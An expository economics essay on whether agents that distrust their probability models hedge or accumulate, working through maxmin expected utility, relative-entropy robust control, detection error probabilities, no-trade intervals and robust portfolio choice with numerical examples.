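# Do agents that distrust their own models hedge or accumulate? Robust control and ambiguity aversion

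## What it means to distrust a model, and what would count as hedging or accumulating

Robust control and ambiguity aversion are theories about agents that must act without a probability model they fully trust. Robust control comes from engineering, where designers want a controller to keep working when the equations behind it are somewhat wrong. Economists borrowed it to study central banks, savers and investors. Ambiguity aversion comes from decision theory and began with a thought experiment about drawing balls from urns. Both lead to much the same rule, which is to consider many models instead of one and choose the action that still does acceptably under the worst of them.

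It is less obvious how an agent that follows this advice behaves. It might make smaller bets, commit to less and wait. Or it might gather whatever would be useful in any future, such as money, spare capacity and control over its surroundings, because it cannot tell which future is coming. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent object to the "misplaced wisdom" that admitting uncertainty should make policy passive. They point out that waiting to learn more can do so much harm that a prudent policymaker takes at least some action now.

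Suppose a reservoir manager no longer trusts her rainfall forecast. She has to decide how much to bet on it by promising a town a fixed delivery of water next summer, which pays well if the forecast is right and badly if it is wrong. She also has to decide how much water to store behind the dam through the spring, and how hard to intervene, meaning how far to move the gates each time the gauge rises or falls. Distrust of the forecast gives her a reason to promise less water and perhaps a reason to store more, and it may make her move the gates more or less than before. How much she should store depends on whether she fears the forecast predicts too much rain or too little, because a full reservoir protects the town in a drought but makes a flood worse.

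Hedging means arranging one's position so that the outcome depends less on which model is true. An observer can check for it by working out what the agent ends up with under each model and seeing whether the gap between the best and worst results has narrowed. Accumulation means increasing the total stock of resources or control held for later use, rather than changing what the stock consists of. An observer can check for it by comparing the total before and after. An investor who swaps shares for government bonds hedges without accumulating. If she instead saves an extra tenth of her income and buys more of the same shares, she accumulates, and her outcome depends more on her model than before. Buying insurance is a hedge that reduces the stock, because the premium comes out of it. Control is harder to add up than money or water, but an observer can still count the gates, accounts and permissions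 an agent holds in reserve, or the situations it could still get out of.

How hard an agent intervenes is a separate quantity, the size of its response to a given piece of news. A manager who opens the gates wide after a small rise in the gauge intervenes harder than one who barely opens them, regardless of how much water each has stored.

To tell whether distrust makes an agent hedge or accumulate, it is useful to compare the agent with itself when it trusts its best model completely, because a rich and patient agent accumulates a lot whether or not it has doubts.

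### Ellsberg's urns and the maxmin rule

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as with a fair die. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives this version of the classic example from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour. The mix in urn B is unknown. A person can bet on either colour from either urn, and a winning bet pays $100.

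Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No probability fits these choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think black from B has a chance below one half. By the same reasoning, red from B also has a chance below one half, so the two chances add up to less than one, although every ball in the urn is one colour or the other. Ellsberg called the behaviour deliberate and orderly. Leonard Savage chose this way when asked, even though doing so breaks his own axioms of rational choice. A minority preferred the unknown urn, B, for both colours. The thought experiment shows only that a sensible person can have such an attitude, but laboratory studies have since measured how common each one is.

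The explanation that Gilboa and Schmeidler adopted is that a person facing urn B has too little information to settle on one probability, so she keeps a whole set of them in mind and judges each bet by the least it could be worth. Written out, the value of an action f is

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is the set of probability models, u is utility and E_P is the average under model P. The agent computes this minimum for each action and takes the action with the highest one, hence the name maxmin expected utility. Suppose she thinks urn B holds somewhere between 40 and 60 black balls, and count utility in dollars. A bet on black from B is worth $40 at worst, when there are 40 black balls. A bet on red is also worth $40 at worst, when there are 60. Either bet on urn A is worth $50.

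If she splits the stake, putting half on black and half on red from urn B, she collects $50 whatever the urn contains. Each bet alone was worth $40 to her, but the combination is worth $50. This cannot happen to someone who maximises expected utility under a single probability, because that person values a mixture of two equally good options exactly as much as either one. Uncertainty aversion, one of the axioms behind the maxmin rule, requires an agent who is indifferent between two actions to like a mixture of them at least as much. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that this axiom captures hedging.

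So part of the answer follows from the definition, because the axioms give a maxmin agent a taste for hedges but include nothing comparable about accumulation. Whether the agent also builds up a stock depends on what it could do with one, not on its preferences alone.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in a 1989 paper that an agent's preferences satisfy their axioms if and only if it behaves as if it had a utility function and a set C and followed the maxmin rule. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its choices also determine C uniquely. C therefore describes the agent and may not match what the evidence supports.

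*Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) points out that the axioms describe people who already choose in a certain way, whereas robust control is usually offered as advice to people who do not understand their environment. For the advice to work, someone has to specify which models belong in the set. Occasionally the situation determines the set, as in Barlevy's example of a hiker who walks one mile into a dense forest, perpendicular to a straight road, falls asleep, and wakes with no idea which way she came. The road must touch a circle of radius one mile around her. If she walks a mile in any direction and then follows the circle, she is sure to reach the road within 1 + 2π miles, about 7.28. The path with the shortest worst case, which leaves the circle in places, guarantees that she reaches it within about 6.40 miles. Geometry fixes the set of possibilities for the hiker,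 but a central bank or an investor has to construct its own set of models.

### A baseline model and an imagined opponent

The construction that Hansen and Sargent use starts from a single baseline model, the agent's best guess, which it suspects is only approximately right. In Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, the agent surrounds this baseline with every alternative that lies near it in relative entropy. The relative entropy of an alternative p from a baseline q is the expected log-likelihood ratio,

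R(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)]

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The agent then imagines playing against an opponent, often called adversarial nature, who picks the model in order to hurt it. The opponent has to pay for each unit of distortion at a price θ, the penalty parameter. If U is the utility that an action yields, the value of the action is

V = min over p of { E_p[U] + θ R(p‖q) }

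When θ is high, the opponent faces a heavy penalty for distorting the model, so it stays close to the baseline and the agent hardly departs from ordinary behaviour. Lowering θ lets the opponent move further from the baseline, so the agent guards against more. The opponent is a way of computing a policy that performs acceptably under many models. A reservoir manager can use such a policy without believing that rainfall is hostile or that the model the opponent chooses is true.

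The mathematics is easy when utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s² under the baseline. In that case the opponent's best move is to leave the variance alone and lower the mean by some amount m. A shift of that size has relative entropy m²/(2s²), so the opponent minimises

μ − m + θm²/(2s²)

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m = s²/θ, so the worst-case mean is μ − s²/θ. The penalty for the distortion, θ times its entropy, is s²/(2θ). Adding this to the worst-case mean gives the action's value, μ − s²/(2θ).

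If μ = 10, s = 2 and θ = 4, the opponent lowers the mean by s²/θ = 4/4 = 1, to 9. The entropy of the shift is 1/8, so the opponent's penalty is 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, and the agent values the action at 9 + 0.5 = 9.5. The value always lies halfway between the baseline mean and the worst-case mean, because the penalty offsets half of the reduction in the mean. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture from an open online series on computational economics, works through the same case in different notation.

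The agent in effect penalizes variance, subtracting s²/(2θ) from the action's value, so a sure 9.6 beats an uncertain 10. This penalty is in addition to any risk aversion already in U. An opponent who can distort the model does the most damage where outcomes are already spread out, so an agent that fears the opponent prefers positions with less spread.

In planning problems with linear equations and quadratic costs, an agent that trusts its model follows the same rule however noisy its surroundings are, although more noise makes it worse off. If the agent doubts its model, the amount of noise also affects the rule. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* separates the calculation into a planning step and a forecasting step. The planning step is the same for both agents, but the doubting agent slants its forecasts toward worse outcomes. In a standard model of saving, this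 leads it to save more.

Some versions of the theory give the opponent a fixed allowance of entropy instead of penalizing its use. Economists call these constraint preferences, while multiplier preferences are the version with a penalty. If the payoff is normally distributed, an opponent with allowance η uses all of it and lowers the mean by s√(2η). An allowance of 1/8 takes the mean from 10 to 9, as before, but the agent values the action at 9 because there is no penalty to add back. The choice between the two versions also matters when the agent can choose the size of its bet, because doubling the stake quadruples the agent's markdown under multiplier preferences, where it is proportional to the variance, but only doubles it under constraint preferences, where it is proportional to the standard deviation.

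### Keeping the set of models reasonable

Everything so far depends on θ, which nobody can look up. An agent with a low enough θ would fear models that past data easily rule out. Researchers usually address this by asking how easily a statistician could tell the feared model from the baseline. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use statistical detection theory this way to work out how much misspecification a decision maker should fear given its historical record.

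The measure is the detection error probability, the chance that a statistical test on the available data picks the wrong one of two models. It averages the probabilities of two mistakes, choosing the feared model when the baseline produced the data and choosing the baseline when the feared model did. At 50 percent, the test does no better than a coin toss. Near zero, it would almost certainly have detected the feared model by now if that model were true.

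For two normal models with variance one and means that differ by δ, the test amounts to asking which mean the sample average is closer to. It fails when the average falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, a distance δ/2 from the truth. The average of N observations has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so the probability of error is

Φ(−δ√N/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With δ = 0.2 and N = 100, the midpoint lies 0.1 away and the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the test fails when the average is off by more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction. That happens about 16 percent of the time. With 25 observations the figure is about 31 percent, and with 400 it is about 2 percent.

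This lets us judge the θ of 4 in the earlier example, where the opponent moved the mean by 1 when the standard deviation was 2, a shift of half a standard deviation. If the agent has seen 100 independent draws from the same process, a test would confuse the two models less than 1 percent of the time, so the agent fears a model that its own data almost rule out. The table repeats the calculation for other values of θ, keeping μ = 10, s = 2 and 100 observations.

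| θ | Worst-case mean | Value of the action | Shift in standard deviations | Detection error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.00 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.50 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 40 | 9.9 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 40% |

An agent that guards against models a test would miss 16 percent of the time should use a θ of 10. If it later has 400 observations and keeps the same 16 percent, θ rises to 20 and the worst-case mean to 9.8, so the agent distrusts its model less when it has more data.

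Detection errors also help with the problem that doubt about a model can look exactly like dislike of risk. The minimum over models in the penalised rule equals −θ log E_q[exp(−U/θ)]. QuantEcon's lecture *Doubts or Variability?* explains that the same expression describes an agent that trusts its model entirely and has a strong extra aversion to risk. Thomas Tallarini had matched the returns on shares and safe bonds using risk-aversion coefficients of about 50 if consumption follows a random walk, and about 75 if it fluctuates around a trend. Robert Lucas objected that nobody has found numbers like that in people's portfolios or insurance deductibles. In the 2009 paper on which the lecture draws, also called *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent reinterpreted the coefficient as a measure of doubt and used detection error probabilities to set it. Plausible error rates brought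 the theory close to the market data. When they held the error rate fixed, Tallarini's two models of consumption gave virtually identical asset prices, even though he had needed very different risk-aversion coefficients for them.

That is a good argument for measuring fear of misspecification by detection error probabilities instead of comparing raw values of θ across problems. It does not prove that investors doubt their models. Someone who sees only that an agent avoids variance cannot tell whether it distrusts its model or simply dislikes risk.

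### When every model on the list may be wrong

The reservoir manager faces ambiguity if she has rainfall models from two hydrologists and doesn't know which to believe. She may also worry about misspecification, the possibility that the true process differs from every model she has written down, perhaps because both hydrologists missed a change in how farmers upstream use the land. Ellsberg's urn B involves only ambiguity, because the number of black balls must be between 0 and 100, and one of those 101 possibilities is correct. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) calls knowing that the correct possibility is on the list a luxury that is rare in serious decisions.

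Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, treat the two worries separately within a single rule. The agent has a set Q of structured models, each with a scientific or practical argument behind it. Around them lie unstructured models, which have no such argument and serve only to represent ways in which the structured ones could be off. In its most tractable form the rule is

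V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

The opponent may choose any model p, but incurs a penalty that depends on p's distance from the nearest structured model. The agent gets the same value by computing the penalised value under each structured model and taking the lowest. If Q contains a single model, this is the penalised rule of Hansen and Sargent. If θ is infinite, the opponent cannot leave Q, and the rule becomes maxmin over the listed models. So an agent that applies maxmin to a list of models is cautious about which of them is right but unconcerned that they might all be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such an agent misspecification neutral.

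The distinction can change which model the agent worries about. Suppose an action yields utility with mean 10 and variance 4 under one structured model, and mean 9.7 and variance 1 under a second. A maxmin agent compares the means and values the action at 9.7, so it worries about the second model. An agent that also fears misspecification, with θ = 4, values the action at 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 under the first model and 9.7 − 0.125 = 9.575 under the second, so it worries about the first model despite its higher mean.

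The relative entropy penalty is infinite for any alternative that gives a positive probability to an event that has zero probability under every structured model. An agent of this type can therefore treat a remote danger as more likely than its models imply, but it never prepares for a danger that all of them rule out.

Under the smooth ambiguity preferences that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, the agent assigns probabilities to the models themselves and averages a function φ of the expected utility under each, rather than using the worst case. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes actions whose expected utility varies from model to model. If φ is linear, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

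### Does the worst case deserve so much attention?

Many economists dislike worst-case rules because they seem to base decisions on the least believable model. Lars Svensson, whom Barlevy quotes, warned that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control". The hiker's robust path illustrates his concern. It is designed for the case in which she guesses wrong at every turn, so she gives up shortcuts that would usually bring her to the road sooner. Hansen and Sargent partly agree. They write that attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal times, and this is a reason to penalize the opponent for distorting the model rather than let it do so freely.

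Barlevy answers that an agent that had probabilities for its models would not need a worst-case rule, and an agent without them has no basis for calling the worst case unlikely. The logic is fair, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks people usually have a rough idea of the probabilities. He also observes that in many problems a policy that is best in the worst case is close to best in neighbouring cases, so it protects against more than one freak event. His most practical answer is that the agent restricts the set of models in advance. If the distance or the penalty is tied to detection errors, the agent excludes models it could easily reject using past data, and the worst case is only the worst among those it could not distinguish from the baseline.

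This restriction excludes more models when there is more data. With 400 observations and a tolerance of 16 percent, the feared mean lies a tenth of a standard deviation from the baseline, which few people would call paranoid. With 25 observations, it lies four tenths away. When the sample is small, the set is wide and can include models that a well-informed person would dismiss for reasons unrelated to the sample. The tolerance is also a convention, since there is no theorem showing that 16 percent is a better choice than 5 percent.

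Christopher Sims raised a different objection, that worst-case rules violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would prefer one action to another whether or not an event happens should also prefer it before knowing whether the event will happen. People who violate it can in theory accept a series of bets that will almost certainly lose them money. Barlevy replies that a decision maker who knows of this danger and still wants protection against the worst case has made no logical mistake. Sims would have policymakers assign subjective probabilities to their models and minimise expected loss, but he thought robust calculations could still be used to find the beliefs that would justify the robust choice and check whether they are plausible. In the normal example, an agent with a θ of 10 has a baseline mean of 10 but guards against a mean of 9.6, and its manager can reasonably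 ask whether she could believe the mean is 9.6. Sometimes no beliefs would justify the robust choice. Barlevy notes that the hiker's robust path would not minimise the expected distance under any distribution of the road's location.

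## Theory of betting: why a worst-case investor may refuse to trade

An investor who trusts a single probability nearly always finds something to bet on. If she thinks an event has a 45 percent chance of happening, and a dealer trades tickets that pay $1 when it happens, she wants to buy tickets at 44 cents and sell them at 46. A maxmin investor may turn down both offers. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, proved that she stays out of the market over a range of prices.

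### The no-trade interval

Suppose the maxmin investor thinks the event's probability could be anything from 0.30 to 0.60. She starts with certain wealth W and can buy n tickets at price p each. She can also sell short (negative n), which means selling tickets she does not own and paying the buyer whatever they yield. If her utility equals her wealth and the event has probability q, her expected utility is W + n(q − p).

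The worst q for a buyer is 0.30, because she wants the event to happen. The worst q for a short seller is 0.60. The maxmin value of a position is therefore

V(n) = W + n(0.30 − p) when she buys

V(n) = W + |n|(p − 0.60) when she sells short

Buying helps only if the price is below 0.30, and selling short helps only if it is above 0.60. At a price of 0.45, her worst-case expected loss is 0.15 per ticket whichever side she takes, so she holds nothing. Her no-trade interval runs from 0.30 to 0.60, the lowest and highest expected payoffs of the ticket over her set of models.

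Risk aversion does not change the ends of this interval. A risk-averse investor values a gamble at no more than its average payoff, so a position that loses on average under the worst model is still worse than holding nothing. Just outside the interval she takes at least a small position, because the expected gain grows in proportion to the size of the position, while the disutility of the risk grows roughly with the square of that size.

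The table compares the maxmin investor with an investor who trusts the probability 0.45. Both have utility −exp(−w/100), where w is final wealth in dollars. With this utility, an investor who trusts a probability q holds 100 × log[q(1 − p)/((1 − q)p)] tickets. The maxmin investor uses the same formula, with q = 0.30 when she buys and q = 0.60 when she sells short.

| Price | Investor who trusts 0.45 | Maxmin investor, 0.30 to 0.60 |
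|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | buys 90 | buys 25 |
| 0.35 | buys 42 | holds none |
| 0.45 | holds none | holds none |
| 0.55 | sells 40 short | holds none |
| 0.70 | sells 105 short | sells 44 short |

The investor who trusts 0.45 stays out at only one price. Distrust also makes the maxmin investor bet less when she does trade. At a price of 0.25, both investors buy, but the maxmin investor buys fewer than a third as many tickets. An earlier version of the paper, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (Dow and Werlang, 1988), defines an increase in uncertainty aversion and shows that it widens the no-trade interval.

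### What an owner does

The theorem assumes that the investor's wealth is certain to begin with. If it isn't, she may trade even at a price inside her no-trade interval. Suppose she already owns one ticket and a dealer offers her 0.45 for it. The ticket's worst-case expected value is 0.30, so she sells. If she had instead sold a ticket short, her worst-case expected payout would be 0.60, so she would buy the ticket back for 0.45. At this price, whatever position she starts with, she moves to one whose payoff does not depend on the event.

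That position need not be zero tickets. Suppose the reservoir manager must pay a $1 penalty if there is a drought, and the ticket pays $1 in a drought. Holding one ticket makes her wealth certain. Without it, her worst-case expected loss is $0.60, so she buys it at any price below $0.60. *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (Epstein and Schneider, 2010) accordingly places the inertia of maxmin investors at portfolios that hedge ambiguity.

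A different theory does make the investor keep her current position. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, also gives her a set of probability models but drops the assumption that she can compare any two options. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every model. Selling her ticket for 0.45 is a good deal if the event has a 30 percent chance and a bad deal if it has a 60 percent chance, so she cannot rank selling against keeping. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she gives up the status quo only for something she prefers, so she keeps the ticket at 0.45 and sells only above 0.60.

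An investor of Bewley's kind who owns no tickets buys below 0.30 and sells short above 0.60, as the maxmin investor does. The two theories agree when an investor's wealth is certain, but can disagree when she is already exposed to the risk. Suppose an insurer thinks the chance of a drought is between 0.40 and 0.50, and charges slightly more than 0.50 to cover the manager's $1 penalty. A maxmin manager buys the cover. A manager who follows Bewley's theory and measures utility in money refuses to pay more than 0.30, because a higher price is a loss under one of her models, so she goes uninsured. Bewley makes the same comparison, writing that people with maxmin preferences "would be very apt to buy insurance". He suggests that inertia may explain why many insurance markets do not exist and why many people hold poorly diversified portfolios.

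So distrust of models is not enough to make an agent hedge. It also matters whether the agent judges each position by its worst case or compares every change with what it already has. Bewley assumes the second, which he calls consistent with rationality but not a consequence of it, and he gives an example in which it does harm. A borrower will later earn either 3 or 5, and puts the chance of the low income between one sixth and one third. She ignores the possibility that someone may offer her insurance in the meantime and borrows 2, which is a defensible choice. When the offer comes, she turns it down because the insurance loses under her most optimistic model. If she had borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance if offered it, she would have done better under all her models, however unlikely the offer was. Bewley defends the assumption by arguing that nobody can plan for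 everything, and that people who have to improvise may sensibly keep to their plans until they see a clear improvement.

### The kink at the certain position

At a price of 0.45, the maxmin value V(n) rises with a slope of 0.15 up to n = 0 and then falls with a slope of −0.15. The kink at zero arises because the worst-case model depends on the position. The worst case is an expected payoff of 0.60 per ticket for a short seller and 0.30 for a buyer, so even the smallest position has a worst-case expected loss of 0.15 per ticket. The choice of model makes no difference only at n = 0, where the outcome is certain.

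Smooth ambiguity preferences have no such corner. Suppose an investor gives equal weight to the probabilities 0.30 and 0.60 and values a position at

½φ(n(0.30 − p)) + ½φ(n(0.60 − p))

where φ is concave. The slope of this expression at n = 0 is φ′(0)(0.45 − p), which is zero at only one price. If φ(x) = −exp(−x/10), she buys about 4.5 tickets at a price of 0.44. If she is ten times as averse to ambiguity, with φ(x) = −exp(−x), she buys about 0.45 of a ticket. Stronger aversion keeps shrinking the position but never brings it to zero.

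Multiplier preferences, the version of robust control with a penalty θ, behave in the same way. An investor who counts utility in money, has a baseline probability of 0.45 and sets θ = 100 holds exactly the positions in the table's column for the investor who trusts 0.45. Halving θ halves those positions. Under constraint preferences the kink returns, because the rule is then maxmin over all models within the opponent's entropy allowance. For the earlier normal payoff with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, an investor with an allowance of 1/8 stays out at every price between 9 and 11, while one with a penalty of θ = 4 buys a tenth of a unit at 9.90. The two ways of modeling a fear of misspecification looked nearly equivalent for a single fixed action, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to trade at all. Epstein and Schneider note that in many settings investors with multiplier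 or smooth preferences behave much like ordinary risk-averse ones, taking smaller positions but responding smoothly to changes in expected returns.

The disagreement is over whether doubt about probabilities still matters when very little is at stake. In the earlier example of urn B, with 40 to 60 black balls, a maxmin investor marks down a bet on black by 10 cents per dollar of prize, whether the prize is $1 or $100. An investor with smooth preferences, equal weights on 40 and 60 balls and φ(x) = −exp(−x/10) marks down the $100 bet by about $4.34 and the $1 bet by about a twentieth of a cent. Experimenters can therefore distinguish the two by reducing the prize and checking whether the markdown per dollar falls.

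### How little the result needs

Dow and Werlang used Choquet expected utility, a close relative of the maxmin rule in which the investor gives each event a weight and the weights need not add up to one. In the ticket example, each weight is the lowest probability the investor considers, 0.30 for the event happening and 0.40 for it not happening. These weights fall short of one by 0.30, which is the width of the no-trade interval.

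Their proof required the weights to be convex, meaning that for any two events, the weight of "either" plus the weight of "both" is at least the sum of the two events' weights. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, show that a weaker condition, super-additivity at certainty, is enough. It requires only that the weights of an event happening and not happening never add up to more than one. If the investor also has a concave utility function, she has a no-trade interval for every asset, including assets that can lose money. Conversely, an investor with a no-trade interval for every asset must meet both conditions, so within Choquet expected utility they cannot be weakened further.

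Chateauneuf and Ventura also state the conditions in terms of behaviour. The investor must be attracted to perfect hedges, meaning that if a mixture of two assets yields a sure payoff, she likes that payoff at least as much as the less attractive asset. She must also like to diversify among assets that rise and fall together, which in this theory means that her utility function is concave. An investor who refuses to bet between two prices therefore has the same preference that makes her buy a hedge.

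These results still depend on a particular formula for preferences. Mukerji and Tallon (2003), in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, tried to do without one. They argued that anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices at all stakes, and who is not attracted to risk when the odds are known, must have a no-trade interval for bets on the unknown urn. *Comment on "Ellsberg's two-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity"* (Higashi, Mukerji and colleagues, 2008), which Tallon also co-wrote, gives a counterexample, an investor with smooth ambiguity preferences who satisfies every assumption but has no such interval. It then repairs the result with additional axioms. The main one, Persistence, requires that an investor who prefers to bet on the known urn still does so when a small bonus is added to the unknown one, however far the prizes and the bonus shrink together.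 In this setting, maxmin investors who make Ellsberg's choices satisfy Persistence, but the investor in the counterexample does not.

A no-trade interval can arise without ambiguity. Some theories of risk, such as those built on disappointment, also produce a kink, so an investor may refuse slightly favourable bets even on a fair coin. Mukerji and Tallon suggest comparing two tickets with the same prizes, one that depends on a real event, such as an election, and one on a spinner with known odds. If the investor's no-trade interval for the election ticket contains a narrower interval for the spinner ticket, or the single price at which she switches between buying and selling the spinner ticket, her preferences show the Ellsberg pattern, so ambiguity must play some part.

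### Ignoring bad news

Distrust can also stop an investor from reacting to information. Illeditsch, Ganguli and Condie, in *Information Inertia*, study a maxmin investor who receives a signal about the future value of a share but does not know how informative the signal is. She knows only that its correlation r with the share's value is positive and lies within some range. Let k be the share's expected gain before the signal arrives, divided by its standard deviation, and let s be the number of standard deviations by which the signal beats expectations, so that bad news is a negative s. An investor who trusts a particular r holds a number of shares proportional to

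(k + rs)/(1 − r²)

The numerator reflects the expected gain after the news, and the denominator reflects the variance that remains. When the news is bad, a high correlation lowers the expected gain but also leaves less uncertainty, so the worst case is not obvious. An investor who holds shares fears the correlation that minimises the gain per unit of remaining risk, (k + rs)/√(1 − r²). Setting the derivative to zero gives r = −s/k. If that value is within her range, her holding is proportional to

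(k − s²/k)/(1 − s²/k²) = k

The signal has dropped out, and she holds exactly what she would have held with no news at all.

In the paper's illustration, the signal explains somewhere between 20 and 80 percent of the variance in the share's value. The investor trims her holding on mildly bad news, then keeps it constant as the news goes from half a standard deviation to a full standard deviation worse than expected. She sells more if the news is worse than that, and holds nothing when it is 1.25 to 2.5 standard deviations worse. This range is another form of the no-trade interval, because the expected gain is positive under some correlations and negative under others.

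In the band between a half and one, by contrast, she is exposed to the share and away from any kink, yet she still does not respond. An investor who trusted an intermediate correlation would sell. So an agent that fears misreading the news can keep an exposure that a more trusting agent would reduce.

Illeditsch and colleagues estimate how often this might happen if investors use the ratio of dividends to prices to predict stock returns. They set the range of correlations using a 99 percent confidence interval based on 84 observations. In this estimate, between 8 and 20 percent of bad news leaves the investor's holding unchanged.

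### When the refusal survives in a market

Two people who start with certain wealth may disagree about an event and still not bet on it. Suppose one thinks its probability is between 0.30 and 0.60, and the other thinks it is between 0.50 and 0.80. If they trusted the midpoints, 0.45 and 0.65, they would bet at any price in between. As maxmin investors they do not, because the more optimistic one would pay at most 0.50 and the other would want at least 0.60 to sell the bet. They would bet only if their ranges did not overlap. Bewley makes this argument for his own theory, observing that people often disagree but seldom bet outside casinos and race tracks.

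Investors cannot all refuse to hold an asset that someone has to own, such as the shares of existing companies. If every investor's range of probabilities is 0.30 to 0.60, nobody wants the asset at 0.45, so its price falls below 0.30, where they are willing to own it. Their distrust then lowers the price instead of keeping them out of the market. If enough other investors trust a probability of 0.45, they may hold the whole supply at a price above 0.30 while the maxmin investors stay out, which is one proposed explanation for why many households own no shares.

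Prices can also fail to react to news. If all investors are of the kind that Illeditsch and colleagues describe, the price of the whole stock market does not respond to bad news within a certain range. The effect disappears if investors are risk neutral. It also disappears if the news concerns only one company, because diversified investors do not care about the variance of a single company. If some investors trust a single model, the price does respond, though much less than it would if all of them did.

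Whether people trade to hedge depends on which theory they follow. *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2012) considers two people whose incomes are mirror images, so pooling them would remove all uncertainty. Each income has a risky part with known probabilities and an ambiguous part whose average change per period could be anything from −κ to κ. Both parts have a variance of 1 per period, and both people have a constant risk aversion of 1. Maxmin investors pool everything, however large κ is.

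Bewley's investors agree to pool their incomes only if pooling is better under every model. Under her most optimistic model, each investor expects the ambiguous part of her income to grow by κ per period. The two variances each reduce the value of her income by one half, so keeping it is worth κ − 1, while pooling is worth zero. The investors can therefore insure each other completely when κ is at most 1. When κ is larger, each prefers to keep her own income under at least one model, so full insurance is no longer possible. In one equilibrium, they then insure the risky part but do not trade the ambiguous part. There are infinitely many other equilibria, including nearby ones with a little trade, so the theory does not predict exactly how much insurance is lost.

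These results concern how much of an investor's wealth depends on which model is true. In the maxmin case, the owner's ticket is worth between 0.30 and 0.60 before she sells, depending on the model. Afterwards she has 0.45 under every model, so she has hedged. But her total wealth at market prices is unchanged, because she has exchanged a ticket priced at 0.45 for the same amount in cash. Dow and Werlang's investor starts with a fixed W and chooses only n. She cannot save more, earn more or influence the event. An investor who would build up a large reserve if she could save and one who would spend everything could both satisfy the theorem and hold the same number of tickets.

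## Theory of investing: when distrust of models raises the demand for safe assets

In the textbook portfolio problem, an investor divides her wealth between equities and a riskless bond and can change the split at any moment. Robert Merton solved this problem in 1969 for an investor who trusts her model. She keeps a fraction (μ − r)/(γσ²) of her wealth in equities, where μ is the expected annual return on equities, σ is their volatility, r is the bond's return, and γ is her relative risk aversion. This fraction doesn't depend on how rich she is or how long she has left to invest.

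Maenhout (2004), in *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, gave this investor a fear of misspecification. She then keeps the fraction

a = (μ − r)/((γ + η)σ²)

in equities and the rest in the bond. Here η measures the strength of her concern for robustness (earlier the letter stood for an allowance of entropy). She holds the same portfolio as a trusting investor whose risk aversion is γ + η.

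### Where the rule comes from

Adversarial nature lowers the expected return on equities by h standard deviations, from μ to μ − hσ, and incurs a penalty of θh²/2, but leaves volatility unchanged. Distorting only the mean makes sense because investors who observe prices often enough can measure volatility almost exactly but still need many years of data to estimate the average return.

With a fraction a of her wealth W in equities, the investor loses ahσ of expected growth. Let V be her expected lifetime utility and V_W the utility of one more dollar. The distortion costs her ahσWV_W, and nature does the most damage, net of the penalty, when

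h = aσWV_W/θ

Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, works through what happens next. If θ is constant, the distortion depends on her wealth. When γ is above 1, WV_W shrinks as she gets richer. With γ = 5, doubling her wealth divides it by about 16, so she would lose most of her doubts about equities just by making money. Maenhout avoids this by tying the penalty to V:

θ = (1 − γ)V/η

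Under the power utility that both Merton and Maenhout use, WV_W equals (1 − γ)V, so wealth cancels and h = ηaσ. The premium she fears is then μ − r − ηaσ², which is lower the more equities she holds. Merton's formula with this premium in place of μ − r gives

a = (μ − r − ηaσ²)/(γσ²)

and solving for a produces Maenhout's rule.

Suppose equities return 6 percent a year more than the bond, with a volatility of 16 percent, and γ = 5. An investor who trusts these figures puts 0.06/(5 × 0.0256), or about 47 percent, of her wealth in equities. If she distrusts them with η = 5, she puts in about 23 percent, as if the premium were 3 percent. The difference between the two premiums is 0.19 of the annual standard deviation, so a test to tell them apart using 100 years of returns would give the wrong answer about 17 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other values of η.

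| η | Wealth in equities | Premium she fears | Detection error probability, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 4.3% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 3.0% | 17% |
| 15 | 12% | 1.5% | 8% |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Even the investor in the last row, who owns no equities, fears something that a century of data would fail to detect 3 percent of the time. Average returns are so hard to measure that a modest doubt about them can lead an investor to hold no equities. If she had 400 years of data and kept the 17 percent tolerance, η would fall to about 1.7 and she would hold 35 percent in equities. This fits Maenhout's remark that a robust investor's effective risk aversion is specific to her environment.

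### More bonds, but no more wealth

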